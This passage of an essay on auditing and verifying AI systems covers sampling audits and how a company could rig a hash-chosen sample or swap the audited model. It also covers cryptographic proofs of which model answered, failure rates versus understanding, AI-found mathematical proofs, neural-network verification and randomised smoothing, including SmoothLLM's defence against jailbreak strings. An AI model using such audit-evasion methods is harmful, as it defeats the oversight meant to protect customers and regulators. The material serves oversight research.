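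Suppose Victor films all 20 rounds and shows the film to a friend. The friend has no good reason to be convinced, because Peggy and Victor could have agreed on the branches beforehand. They could also have filmed about 40 rounds and cut out the failures, much as an auditor might discard bad samples. Victor knows that he chose the branches by chance and that there were no other rounds, but his friend can't confirm either from the film.

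A scheme based on the work of Fiat and Shamir, in *How to Prove Yourself*, does the same with numbers. Peggy claims to know a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Her secret is 10, because 100 is 77 + 23. Anyone could find that by trial, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, finding such a root is as hard as factorising the larger number. Each round has three steps:

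1. Peggy picks a random number, say 5, and sends Victor the remainder of its square, which is 25.
2. Victor tosses a coin and asks either for the random number or for its product with the secret.
3. If Victor asked for the random number, Peggy sends 5, and Victor checks that its square is 25. If he asked for the product, she sends 50, and he checks that 50<sup>2</sup> and 25 × 23 leave the same remainder. Both leave 36.

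Someone who could answer both questions could divide 50 by 5 and get the secret. A cheat who doesn't know the secret can therefore prepare for only one of them, and gets caught half the time.

But a cheat who knows the question in advance never gets caught. If Victor is going to ask for the product, the cheat can choose 4 as the answer and work backwards to an opening number of 71. This passes the check, because 71 × 23 and 4<sup>2</sup> both leave a remainder of 16. Anyone can fabricate a thousand passing rounds this way without knowing the secret. The written record therefore proves nothing to a reader who didn't choose the questions, even when it comes from an honest exchange.

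*Challenging epistemology* (2008) concludes that interactive zero-knowledge proofs are not mathematical proofs, and argues against the idea that persuasiveness alone makes something a proof.

### Making the check public

Fiat and Shamir replaced Victor with a hash function. Peggy prepares the opening numbers for all the rounds and puts them through a public hash function, and the result determines the questions. She can't work backwards from the questions, because she doesn't learn them until she has fixed the opening numbers, and changing any of those gives a new set of questions. A reader can recalculate the hash, confirm that Peggy answered the right questions, and check the answers, so the record can convince people who weren't there.

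This relies on the hash function being as unpredictable as Victor's coin. *From Identification to Signatures via the Fiat–Shamir Transform* notes that earlier security analyses treated the function as a "random oracle", an idealised source that gives a random answer to each new input. Real hash functions are fixed programs, so the reader has to accept that they are close enough to this ideal.

The reader must also allow for failed attempts that nobody saw. With 20 rounds, a cheat can guess the questions, prepare opening numbers to fit, and keep trying until the hash matches the guess. That takes about a million tries, which a laptop can make in seconds. With 128 rounds, it takes about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> tries, far more than any computer could make.

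An auditor could choose conversations using a hash of the frozen log instead of a lottery. But before freezing the log, the company could add a harmless conversation, check which sample the new hash selects, and repeat until it gets a sample with no failures. If the model fails 1% of the time, this would take about 20 tries on average for a sample of 300. The sample would need about 9,100 conversations to keep the company's chance of success below 5% over 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> tries. With a single lottery draw after the company freezes the log, 300 conversations are enough to keep that chance below 5%.

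A mathematician can also choose the bases for testing a number by hashing that number. If the test uses enough rounds to make searching for a composite that happens to pass hopeless, readers can repeat the author's exact steps without trusting the author. This comes very close to meeting Easwaran's definition. It still assumes that bases derived from the hash work as well as random ones, but any reader can examine that assumption. If this is right, readers need to trust the author because of how randomised tests are usually published, and that need can't be the whole reason for rejecting such tests.

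### Proving which model answered

A company could submit a careful model for audit and give its customers a cheaper one. It could also edit the replies before the auditor sees them. Cryptographic proofs can deal with the edited replies and help with the swapped model.

The company publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. For each reply in the audit, the company produces a short proof that the model with that fingerprint computed the reply from its prompt. A zero-knowledge version lets readers check this without seeing the weights, which companies usually want to keep secret. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the reply.

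The proof also has to cover the model's random choices. Suppose a model fails on half of its attempts at a certain prompt. If the company generates ten replies, it has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one good one, and it can truthfully prove that the model produced it. To prevent the company from picking the reply it likes, the random choices must come from a public draw too. The proof must also specify the order in which the computer adds numbers, since rounding differences can change a reply.

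Even with all this in place, the reader still depends on the choice of prompts and on the grading. If an AI model grades the replies, the company can prove that the stated grader gave the stated verdicts, but the verdicts could still be wrong. A valid audit also doesn't show that customers are talking to the audited model. To show that, the company would have to supply proofs for replies in ordinary use, so that customers could check that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the audit.

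## Does a failure rate give understanding of the system?

Suppose the regulator trusts the auditor's finding that the customer-service model's failure rate for the month was below 0.3%. Neither of them can work out from that figure why the model kept customers' data separate, or whether it will still do so after the company adds a new tool. To answer those questions, they would have to understand the system, which philosophers distinguish from knowing a fact about it.

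### What philosophers mean by understanding

You can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing anything about what causes rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses this example to show that knowledge can be easy to get and can consist of isolated facts. Understanding usually involves connections. We understand why a cup of coffee spilled when we connect the spill with the knee that bumped the table. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of how the pieces of information about something explain and support one another.

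Being told the right explanation may not be enough for understanding. Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, retells an example from Duncan Pritchard. A family's house burns down, and the fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused it. The boy knows the cause, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down. Alison Hills gives a moral example. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone learns this from a reliable authority. If they can't answer when asked about eating fish, or animals reared in better conditions, Hills thinks they don't understand why eating meat is wrong.

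Michael Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, calls the missing element grasp and explains it as an ability to recognise instances. The boy can repeat the words "faulty wiring" but presumably couldn't pick out a faulty wire. For Grimm, grasping a cause means seeing how changes in one thing would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another. This suggests testing for grasp by asking what would have happened if the conditions had been different.

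The test also helps distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding, because someone who has only the feeling will tend to give wrong answers about changed conditions. Carl Hempel, who worked on scientific explanation, suspected that understanding was largely a feeling, and conspiracy theories do give some people a strong feeling of having understood. Henk de Regt replied that the feeling and the understanding can each occur without the other.

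Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. The traditional view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that understanding why something happened means knowing its cause. Pritchard and Hills object that someone can know the cause without understanding why the thing happened. Kvanvig and Elgin object that something less than knowledge can be enough for understanding. Grimm (2006) notes in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* that Elgin also thinks understanding sometimes comes from idealisations that aren't true. A standard example is the theory that treats gas molecules as points with no size.

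Grimm defends the traditional view with a comparison from arithmetic. If I take your word that 207 + 86 = 293, I know something that had to be true, but I don't see that it had to be. Telling me that it is a necessary truth wouldn't help, because I would only be accepting another statement. Similarly, the boy accepts a true statement about the cause of the fire, whereas an electrician sees how the wiring led to it. Grimm counts both as knowledge of causes, but only the electrician's as understanding. Sullivan defends a related position in *Understanding*. He argues that ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same abilities, such as answering questions and constructing explanations, that lead many philosophers to consider understanding a form of know-how.

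An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view, someone who understands why a model fails should be able to say what would make it fail more or less often.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose two customer-service models each misstate the company's refund policy in 0.1% of conversations. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in every conversation, whatever the customer writes. The second does so whenever a customer writes in Welsh, which 0.1% of customers do, and never otherwise.

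Counting failures can't distinguish these models. A random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain ten failures on average from either model, and any given number of failures is as likely from one model as from the other. But the models behave very differently when something changes.

| Change | Model that fails at random | Model that fails in Welsh |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh conversations rise from 0.1% to 5% of the total | Failure rate stays at 0.1% | Failure rate rises to 5% |
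| Human staff take over all Welsh conversations | Model still fails in 0.1% of the rest | Model no longer fails |
| A customer who got a wrong answer asks again | Wrong again 1 time in 1,000 | Wrong again every time |
| The company generates three answers and uses the majority | Failure rate falls to about 3 in a million | Failure rate stays at 0.1% |

The company can use the rate to learn how often the model failed in that month's conversations, but not when or why it fails or what would change the rate. It therefore can't use the rate to fill in any row of the table.

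The sample contains more information than the failure rate. If the auditor reads the ten failures and finds that all of them are in Welsh, the failures are almost certainly related to language. If they were unrelated, each failure would have a 0.001 chance of being in Welsh, and the chance that all ten were would be 0.001<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. An auditor who publishes only the rate leaves out this evidence. If the sample contains no failures, there are none to compare.

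Someone who knows that the other model's failures are unrelated to the request also understands something about that model, since they can fill in the middle column. They may still not know why the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.01%.

### Random sampling and random assignment

Ten failures in Welsh don't prove that the language causes them. Perhaps all the Welsh-speaking customers, and no others, use an old version of the company's app that cuts off the refund policy before it reaches the model. The month's records would then look the same whether the language or the app caused the failures. A larger random sample wouldn't help, and neither would reading every conversation, because the two features always occur together.

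To separate them, the auditor can use random assignment, in which chance decides which cases receive a change. The auditor takes 20 English requests about refunds, translates ten chosen at random into Welsh and sends all 20 through the new app. Suppose the model fails on all ten translated requests and none of the others. If translation made no difference, the chance that the ten failures would be exactly the translated requests is 1 in 184,756, because every set of ten was equally likely to be chosen. The auditor can conclude that translation caused the failures. If none of the 20 fails, the auditor can run the same experiment on the app, and then on both features together in case the model fails only when they are combined.

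Because the ten requests were picked at random, they don't differ systematically from the others in topic, length or anything else the customers wrote. The translation may still have changed more than the language, for example by making a request longer or less polite. The auditor could check this by translating some requests into Welsh and back into English. If those succeed, clumsy translation is a less likely cause of failure.

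Models are easier to experiment on than people, because an auditor can send a model the same request in both languages, hundreds of times each. A doctor can't both treat a patient and leave them untreated at the same time.

The experiment doesn't measure how often the model fails in use. Half of the 20 requests failed because the auditor translated half of them. The auditor still needs a random sample of real conversations to estimate the failure rate in use. If the auditor draws the 20 requests at random from the month and then assigns the translations at random, the auditor can also estimate how much translation would affect the month's requests in general, though only roughly with 20 requests.

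So statistical work can give some understanding. Wesley Salmon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that statistical relations help to explain things because they are evidence of causal relations. After the experiment, the auditor can predict what will happen if more customers write in Welsh. But rather like the boy after the fire, the auditor knows what caused the failures without knowing how it caused them. More experiments can improve on this. If the model also fails in Irish, the fault isn't specific to Welsh. If it succeeds in Welsh once the refund policy is also in Welsh, it probably has trouble matching a question in one language with a document in another.

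### When a few inputs cause most of the failures

Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, and their results give a real example of this partial understanding. In the juggling template described earlier, the fraction 2/7 accounted for 82% of one model's failures. In a template about mixing sugar and water for coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from problems whose ratio had a 1 for the cups of water. In another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from problems with the number 35.

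For each template, the researchers also calculated the share of failures that would have to move to other values to spread them evenly. For the name or number with the most uneven failures, this share had a median of 87% across 17 pairs of model and template, and ranged from 21% to 98%. Failures in these problems were therefore often, but not always, concentrated on particular values.

These results are stronger evidence than the observation that ten failures were in Welsh. The researchers combined the names and numbers in every possible way, so 2/7 appeared equally often with each juggler's name and each number of balls. This separates the effects of the features as well as random assignment would. Nothing else in the problem can account for the extra failures, although the fraction may cause them only together with certain other numbers. Someone who knows this can predict which juggling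 problems will go wrong, and that a teacher who never uses 2/7 will avoid about 82% of the failures.

The model's written working shows where the error occurs. In one problem, it correctly works out that half of 168 balls is 84, then gives 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Since 12 is 1/7 of 84, it seems to have left out the doubling. In the coffee template, Qwen converts cups into teaspoons although the problem doesn't call for it. The working doesn't show why 2/7 leads to this slip when other fractions rarely do. Without further tests, nobody could predict how the model would handle 2/9, or 2/7 in a problem about cakes. Some researchers look for such reasons in a model's internal calculations, and a few have built proofs on what they found.

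*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) collects evidence that language models' errors fall into a small number of recurring kinds. One study it cites sorted more than 10,000 failures, from 83 models on 35 datasets, into 17 categories, and the most common categories contained a large part of the total. The paper argues that a targeted fix can deal with each kind. For answers in the wrong format, for instance, a program can set to zero the probability of every token that would break the format. This works even if nobody knows why the model broke the format, so a successful fix isn't always a sign of understanding.

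### Proofs that explain and proofs that don't

Proofs also vary in how much they explain. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example in an interview with Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. He can reject the claim that 131 × 137 is four million without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. Multiplying the numbers gives 17,947, which also refutes the claim, but we learn nothing from it about other pairs. The general argument is that (2*a* + 1)(2*b* + 1) = 2(2*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1, which is always odd. It covers every pair of odd numbers and shows what would change if one of them were even. Buzzard describes understanding as making something "fit in your brain", so that you could produce the result again from the idea.

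Mathematicians accept many proofs that are more like the multiplication. Fallis points out that trial division establishes that a number is prime without giving much insight into why, and the randomised test does no better. He concludes that mathematicians value understanding but don't require it of a proof, so a lack of understanding can't be why they reject randomised tests. Insisting on proofs might still produce more understanding in the long run, even if some proofs explain nothing. Fallis considers a defence of this general form and asks why mathematicians shouldn't then make an exception where a randomised test is known to be reliable. That seems a fair reply for primality, where trial division gives so little insight that an exception would sacrifice almost no understanding.

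The best-known proof that many mathematicians found unsatisfying is that of the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that, for each arrangement, a four-colouring of some smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole map. Every smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so the supposed map can't exist.

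The proof's outline is easy to follow, but the reason that four colours are enough is spread over the case checks. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked version, which removed most of the remaining doubt about those checks but didn't make the theorem easier to understand. Kempe's false proof has arguably taught people more. Percy Heawood, who found the error in 1890, used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and that argument fits on a page.

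### What mathematicians learned from AI proofs in 2026

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge used an AI model to refute the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of map is always reversible if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different starting points to the same destination, so it can't be reversed. Anyone with some algebra can check this. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that such results give the "how" without the "why".

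OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems soon afterwards. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, each came with a Lean proof and the model's own account of how it had reached the result. One extended a theorem that Henry Yuen proved in 2016 about games for two players who share quantum particles but can't communicate. Yuen proved that the players' chance of winning every game falls as they play more games at once, and the AI proof showed that it falls exponentially, which is faster than Yuen had established.

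Few people were better placed than Yuen to understand the new proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), he estimates that checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but he would still not know why the approach made sense, what else one could prove with it, or what it reveals about quantum information. The narration didn't help much, because it goes from stating the problem to "a leap of intuition". He writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". His questions are close to the philosophers' test, because they concern what would happen if someone applied the same idea elsewhere.

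Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 more results in October, and that almost no human had understood any of them at the time. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems no practical method can give even a slightly better approximation than known methods do. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for years, couldn't read the paper without AI help and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". She did learn that the conjecture was true, as she had always believed, and that the same authors' direct proofs of its main applications don't need it. She also thought there might be a more natural proof, and that people had a lot to learn from this one.

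The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November began as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson predicted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which would probably take years. Parts of that work have gone faster. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme compression. It also reports that some leading mathematicians are starting to understand the proof. The number of lines is a poor measure of understanding, since programmers often shorten code by making it harder to read.

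Other AI proofs have been easier to follow. Noga Alon told Scientific American that an AI proof of a well-known conjecture about graphs, which are networks of dots and lines, was surprisingly short. In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places them all, up from 41.6%. Anthropic could trace the advance to Claude's combining recent papers with one from 2000 and treating the zeros on and off the line together instead of separately. Two of the company's mathematicians wrote a concise version for experts.

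It also helps if people developed the method. The September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds used an approach called forcing, which Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean proofs to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way that explains it. In the comments, one reader complained that the problem had been solved without advancing the science. When another asked whether Grigori Perelman had advanced science or just solved a problem, a third replied that mathematicians had since used his techniques for other results. By that standard, it is too early to judge most of the 2026 proofs.

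Producing understanding is becoming a separate job from finding proofs. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Its number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network, which no earlier method had achieved without random choices. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes them as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They first verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Lean can do the verifying, but to simplify an argument, people normally have to work out which steps it depends on and what would go wrong without them, which is likely to give them some understanding.

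There may be too few people to study every new proof. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, reports that Terence Tao warned of "proof indigestion" in a lecture in July, before most of these results appeared. Still, even when nobody understands a proof, all its steps are written down and anyone can study them. A failure rate contains no such steps, so outsiders have only the number to work from if the auditor keeps the transcripts private.

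### Is prediction enough for oversight?

A regulator might say that it doesn't need to understand an AI system if it can predict how often the system will fail. Medicine partly supports this view. A good trial can show that a drug helps patients even if nobody can explain why, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. And an engineer with a convincing but false theory of a model's failures may do more harm than one who relies on a random sample, since the sample's error bound doesn't depend on a theory of why the model fails.

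This works well as long as the model and the mix of customers stay the same. But if the company in the example starts advertising in Wales, the failure rate could rise from 0.1% to 5% for one model and stay at 0.1% for the other. Edge's *Learning By Thinking* makes the related point that explaining why past events happened helps people predict and influence later ones.

The regulator could measure the rate again after every change, but some customers would receive wrong answers before the new rate was known. Simulating the change beforehand avoids this if the simulation is accurate. When OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking was far too low, the researchers had to find out what the forecast depended on before they could improve the simulation.

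Predicting the effect of some changes requires only a little understanding of the system. If the auditor has measured the failure rate in each language, the company can predict the overall rate for a new mix of customers by multiplying each language's share of conversations by its failure rate and adding the results. If 5% of conversations are in Welsh, and the model always fails in Welsh and never in other languages, the overall rate is 5% × 100% + 95% × 0% = 5%. The auditor doesn't need to know why the model fails in Welsh, as long as the rate within each language stays the same.

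A new tool is harder to account for, because no past conversation involved it. Suppose the company connects its model to a lookup tool with the same fault as the one in the shop test. The company could not predict the resulting failures from the old failure rate, even broken down by language. An engineer who understands how the tool works can predict that it will expose one customer's data to another once the database contains two people with the same name and zip code, and can fix it before that happens.

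## What can be proved about an AI system, and what do the proofs leave open?

A trained neural network is a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple comparisons, so engineers can prove properties of it, much as Dijkstra did for a short program. For a very small network, the proof takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network takes two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and calculates 2 max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) − 0.5. The max(0, …) step replaces negative numbers with zero. Engineers call it a ReLU, and many networks contain thousands of them. We want to show that the output is positive whenever *x*<sub>1</sub> is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is between 0.4 and 0.6.

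Interval arithmetic does this by finding the lowest and highest value that each step can produce:

1. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is lowest at 0.9 − 0.6 and highest at 1.1 − 0.4, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Both limits are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. Doubling gives 0.6 to 1.4.
4. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.1 to 0.9.

The output is therefore positive at every point in the region, although there are infinitely many.

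An auditor could instead try 1,000 random points. If all the outputs are positive, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the output is positive in all but at most 0.3% of the region. If someone then added a few neurons that pushed the output below zero inside one square with sides of 0.001, 1,000 random points would miss the square about 97.5% of the time, because it makes up only 1/40,000 of the region. Interval arithmetic can't miss it, because the calculated limits must include the negative outputs.

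### Why the bounds loosen in larger networks

Interval arithmetic treats the inputs to each step as if they could vary independently. Suppose one neuron calculates *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, which lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and another calculates *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the next layer subtracts the second result from the first, interval arithmetic gives 0.6 to 1.4. But the answer is always 2*x*<sub>2</sub>, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The calculated interval is correct but twice as wide as necessary. If this happened in each of ten layers, the final interval would be about 1,000 times too wide. It would probably include negative numbers even if the network never produced one, and the proof would fail.

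Better tools keep a formula for each neuron in terms of the original inputs, so they can simplify the subtraction to 2*x*<sub>2</sub>. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, they also examine each case separately. With 50 such neurons there could be 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, cases. Tools can usually rule out many cases at once, but no known method avoids this growth for every network. Edoardo Manino has built networks that can produce a certain output only if a given logic puzzle has a solution. A fast way to verify every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

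### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on a common set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

The largest network they describe is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The task is to determine whether slight changes to an image could change the label VGG-16 gives it. Some versions of the task allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 of the image's colour values. The transformers in the competition share their basic design with language models but are much smaller than VGG-16. Their makers cut them to two or three layers to make verification possible, and the models classify only about 60% of small images correctly.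 Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen are trying to extend these methods to large GPT models in *ZonoGPT* (2026).

Making a network easier to verify often makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen contributed image classifiers specially trained to be easier to verify. One labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images a tool could prove that the label was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Each proof covers every change up to the stated limit, but only for one image. The 66.0% is a rate measured on test images, so applying it to new images requires the same reasoning as generalising from any other sample.

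The tools can be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an early version of a tool called Agate gave 955. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an answer very close to the limit can depend on the machine. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

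Text is harder to handle, because sentences have no obvious equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. In a competition problem from Marco Casadio and colleagues, a program turns many versions of a question such as "are you a robot?" into lists of 30 numbers, treats each list as a point, and finds the smallest box that contains all the points. If a tool proves that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly, the proof covers any rewording that falls inside, including ones nobody has written yet. But other rewordings may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't show how many do.

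### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing combines a theorem with a random sample. Suppose an attacker may slightly alter a photo of a stop sign. To defend against this, an engineer builds a new classifier around an existing network. The classifier makes many copies of the photo, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label.

Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label can't change within a certain distance of the photo. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a bell curve, and let *p* be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy "stop sign". If *p* is above 1/2, the safe radius is at least

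*R* = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.975) is about 1.96. A fuller version, *R* = (σ/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*q*)), also uses the probability *q* of the second most likely label and can give a larger radius.

The theorem holds because altering the photo only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. If the altered photo is a distance *d* from the original, the probability of "stop sign" can't fall below Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *d*/σ), however the network works. This bound stays above 1/2 as long as *d* is less than *R*.

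Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates it from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign". By the same calculation as for a clean audit, *p* is at least 99.7% at the 95% confidence level. Since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.997) is about 2.75, the safe radius is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. If all of 100,000 copies were labelled "stop sign", the radius would be about 1.0. The theorem is certain, but the lower limit on *p*, and therefore the radius, has up to a 5% chance of being too high. Cohen and colleagues allowed only a 0.1% chance.

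A radius of 0.69 is small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread the change evenly over 150,528 colour values could move each by only about 0.0018, less than half of a single step on a typical screen's 255-step scale. More noise increases the radius for a given *p* but also makes the photo harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard set of photos, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

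Later researchers extended the method to other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds the noise to the training labels instead of the input. The resulting theorem guarantees that a prediction would have been the same even if someone had corrupted up to a certain number of those labels. For simple linear classifiers, the researchers could calculate the bound without sampling, which removes the chance of sampling error.

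*SmoothLLM* (Robey and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to defend language models against strings of characters that trick them into obeying harmful requests. The defence changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that changing a certain number of characters will stop the attack. That assumption could fail if an attacker persuades the model in ordinary words.

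### Proofs from a model's internals

Someone who knows how a network works may be able to prove more with less calculation. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small one-layer transformers they trained to pick the largest number in a short list. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the work grows 64-fold with each number added to the list.

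The researchers found that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can therefore check the lists in groups, based on their largest number and how close the others come to it. For each group, it calculates how much attention the smaller numbers could draw away at worst, and how much that could affect the answer. If the answer is still right in the worst case, it is right for every list in the group. The program counts all other groups as errors, so the network's true accuracy is at least as high as the accuracy the program calculates. Unlike a sampled rate, this bound has no confidence level, because it follows deductively from the weights.

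Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. It makes sense that shorter proofs would require more understanding, since a program can skip a million cases only if there is a reason they all come out the same way. But the researchers call their evidence preliminary and report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

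The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation treats as noise. If 100 small errors each push the answer up or down by 1 at random, they typically shift it by about 10 in total, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which gives 100. This worst-case allowance compounds from step to step and can make the bound useless. The researchers suggest arguing from typical cases instead, although this would give up some certainty.

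The method can also show that an explanation is weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a general test in which the explanation is turned into a proof, then judged for accuracy by how tight the bound is and for simplicity by how little calculation the proof needs. Wu and colleagues did this in 2024 with networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Earlier published explanations of such networks gave no useful bound. All the networks in these studies are tiny, and each task has a right answer that a short program can calculate.

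### Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries

Proofs now reach much further in ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzz testing, which runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes.

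EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

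The theorem covers a program that does one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. It doesn't cover every function in each library. An image library that produces the wrong picture and then exits normally could still satisfy it.

The proofs cover cases that years of testing had missed. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a fault in one image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also repaired faulty code and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions.

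Claude wrote these proofs, but they aren't about Claude, so they don't show how it will respond to a customer. They do suggest a way to protect customers, which is to prove that the customer-service model's database tool returns only records that belong to the logged-in account. No prompt could then make the model reveal another customer's record through that tool, because the tool would never return it. The model could still reveal data that it got some other way, such as from a shared memory of past conversations.

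Researchers can also prove which model produced a reply, which a distrustful reader of an audit would want. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that does this for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, almost 3,000 times as many as VGG-16. This scale is possible because each proof covers one finished computation instead of every possible input. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a reader can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes roughly 72 times as much computation per chip as running the model normally.

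The team proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound. The proof doesn't establish that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand.

### The old dispute about program proofs

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much confidence such proofs deserve. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who receives a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", and saw no reason for this to inspire confidence.

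Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the Anthropic project at 9,000 times that length. The best reply to De Millo and colleagues is that people can scrutinise the checker instead of the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean relies on a small core program, or kernel, which programmers have written in several languages. A fault in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Many experts can study a kernel, and every proof it checks benefits from their work. This answers the worry about mistakes in long proofs, but people still have to read the specification. De Millo and colleagues also objected that specifications of real programs are long and keep changing.

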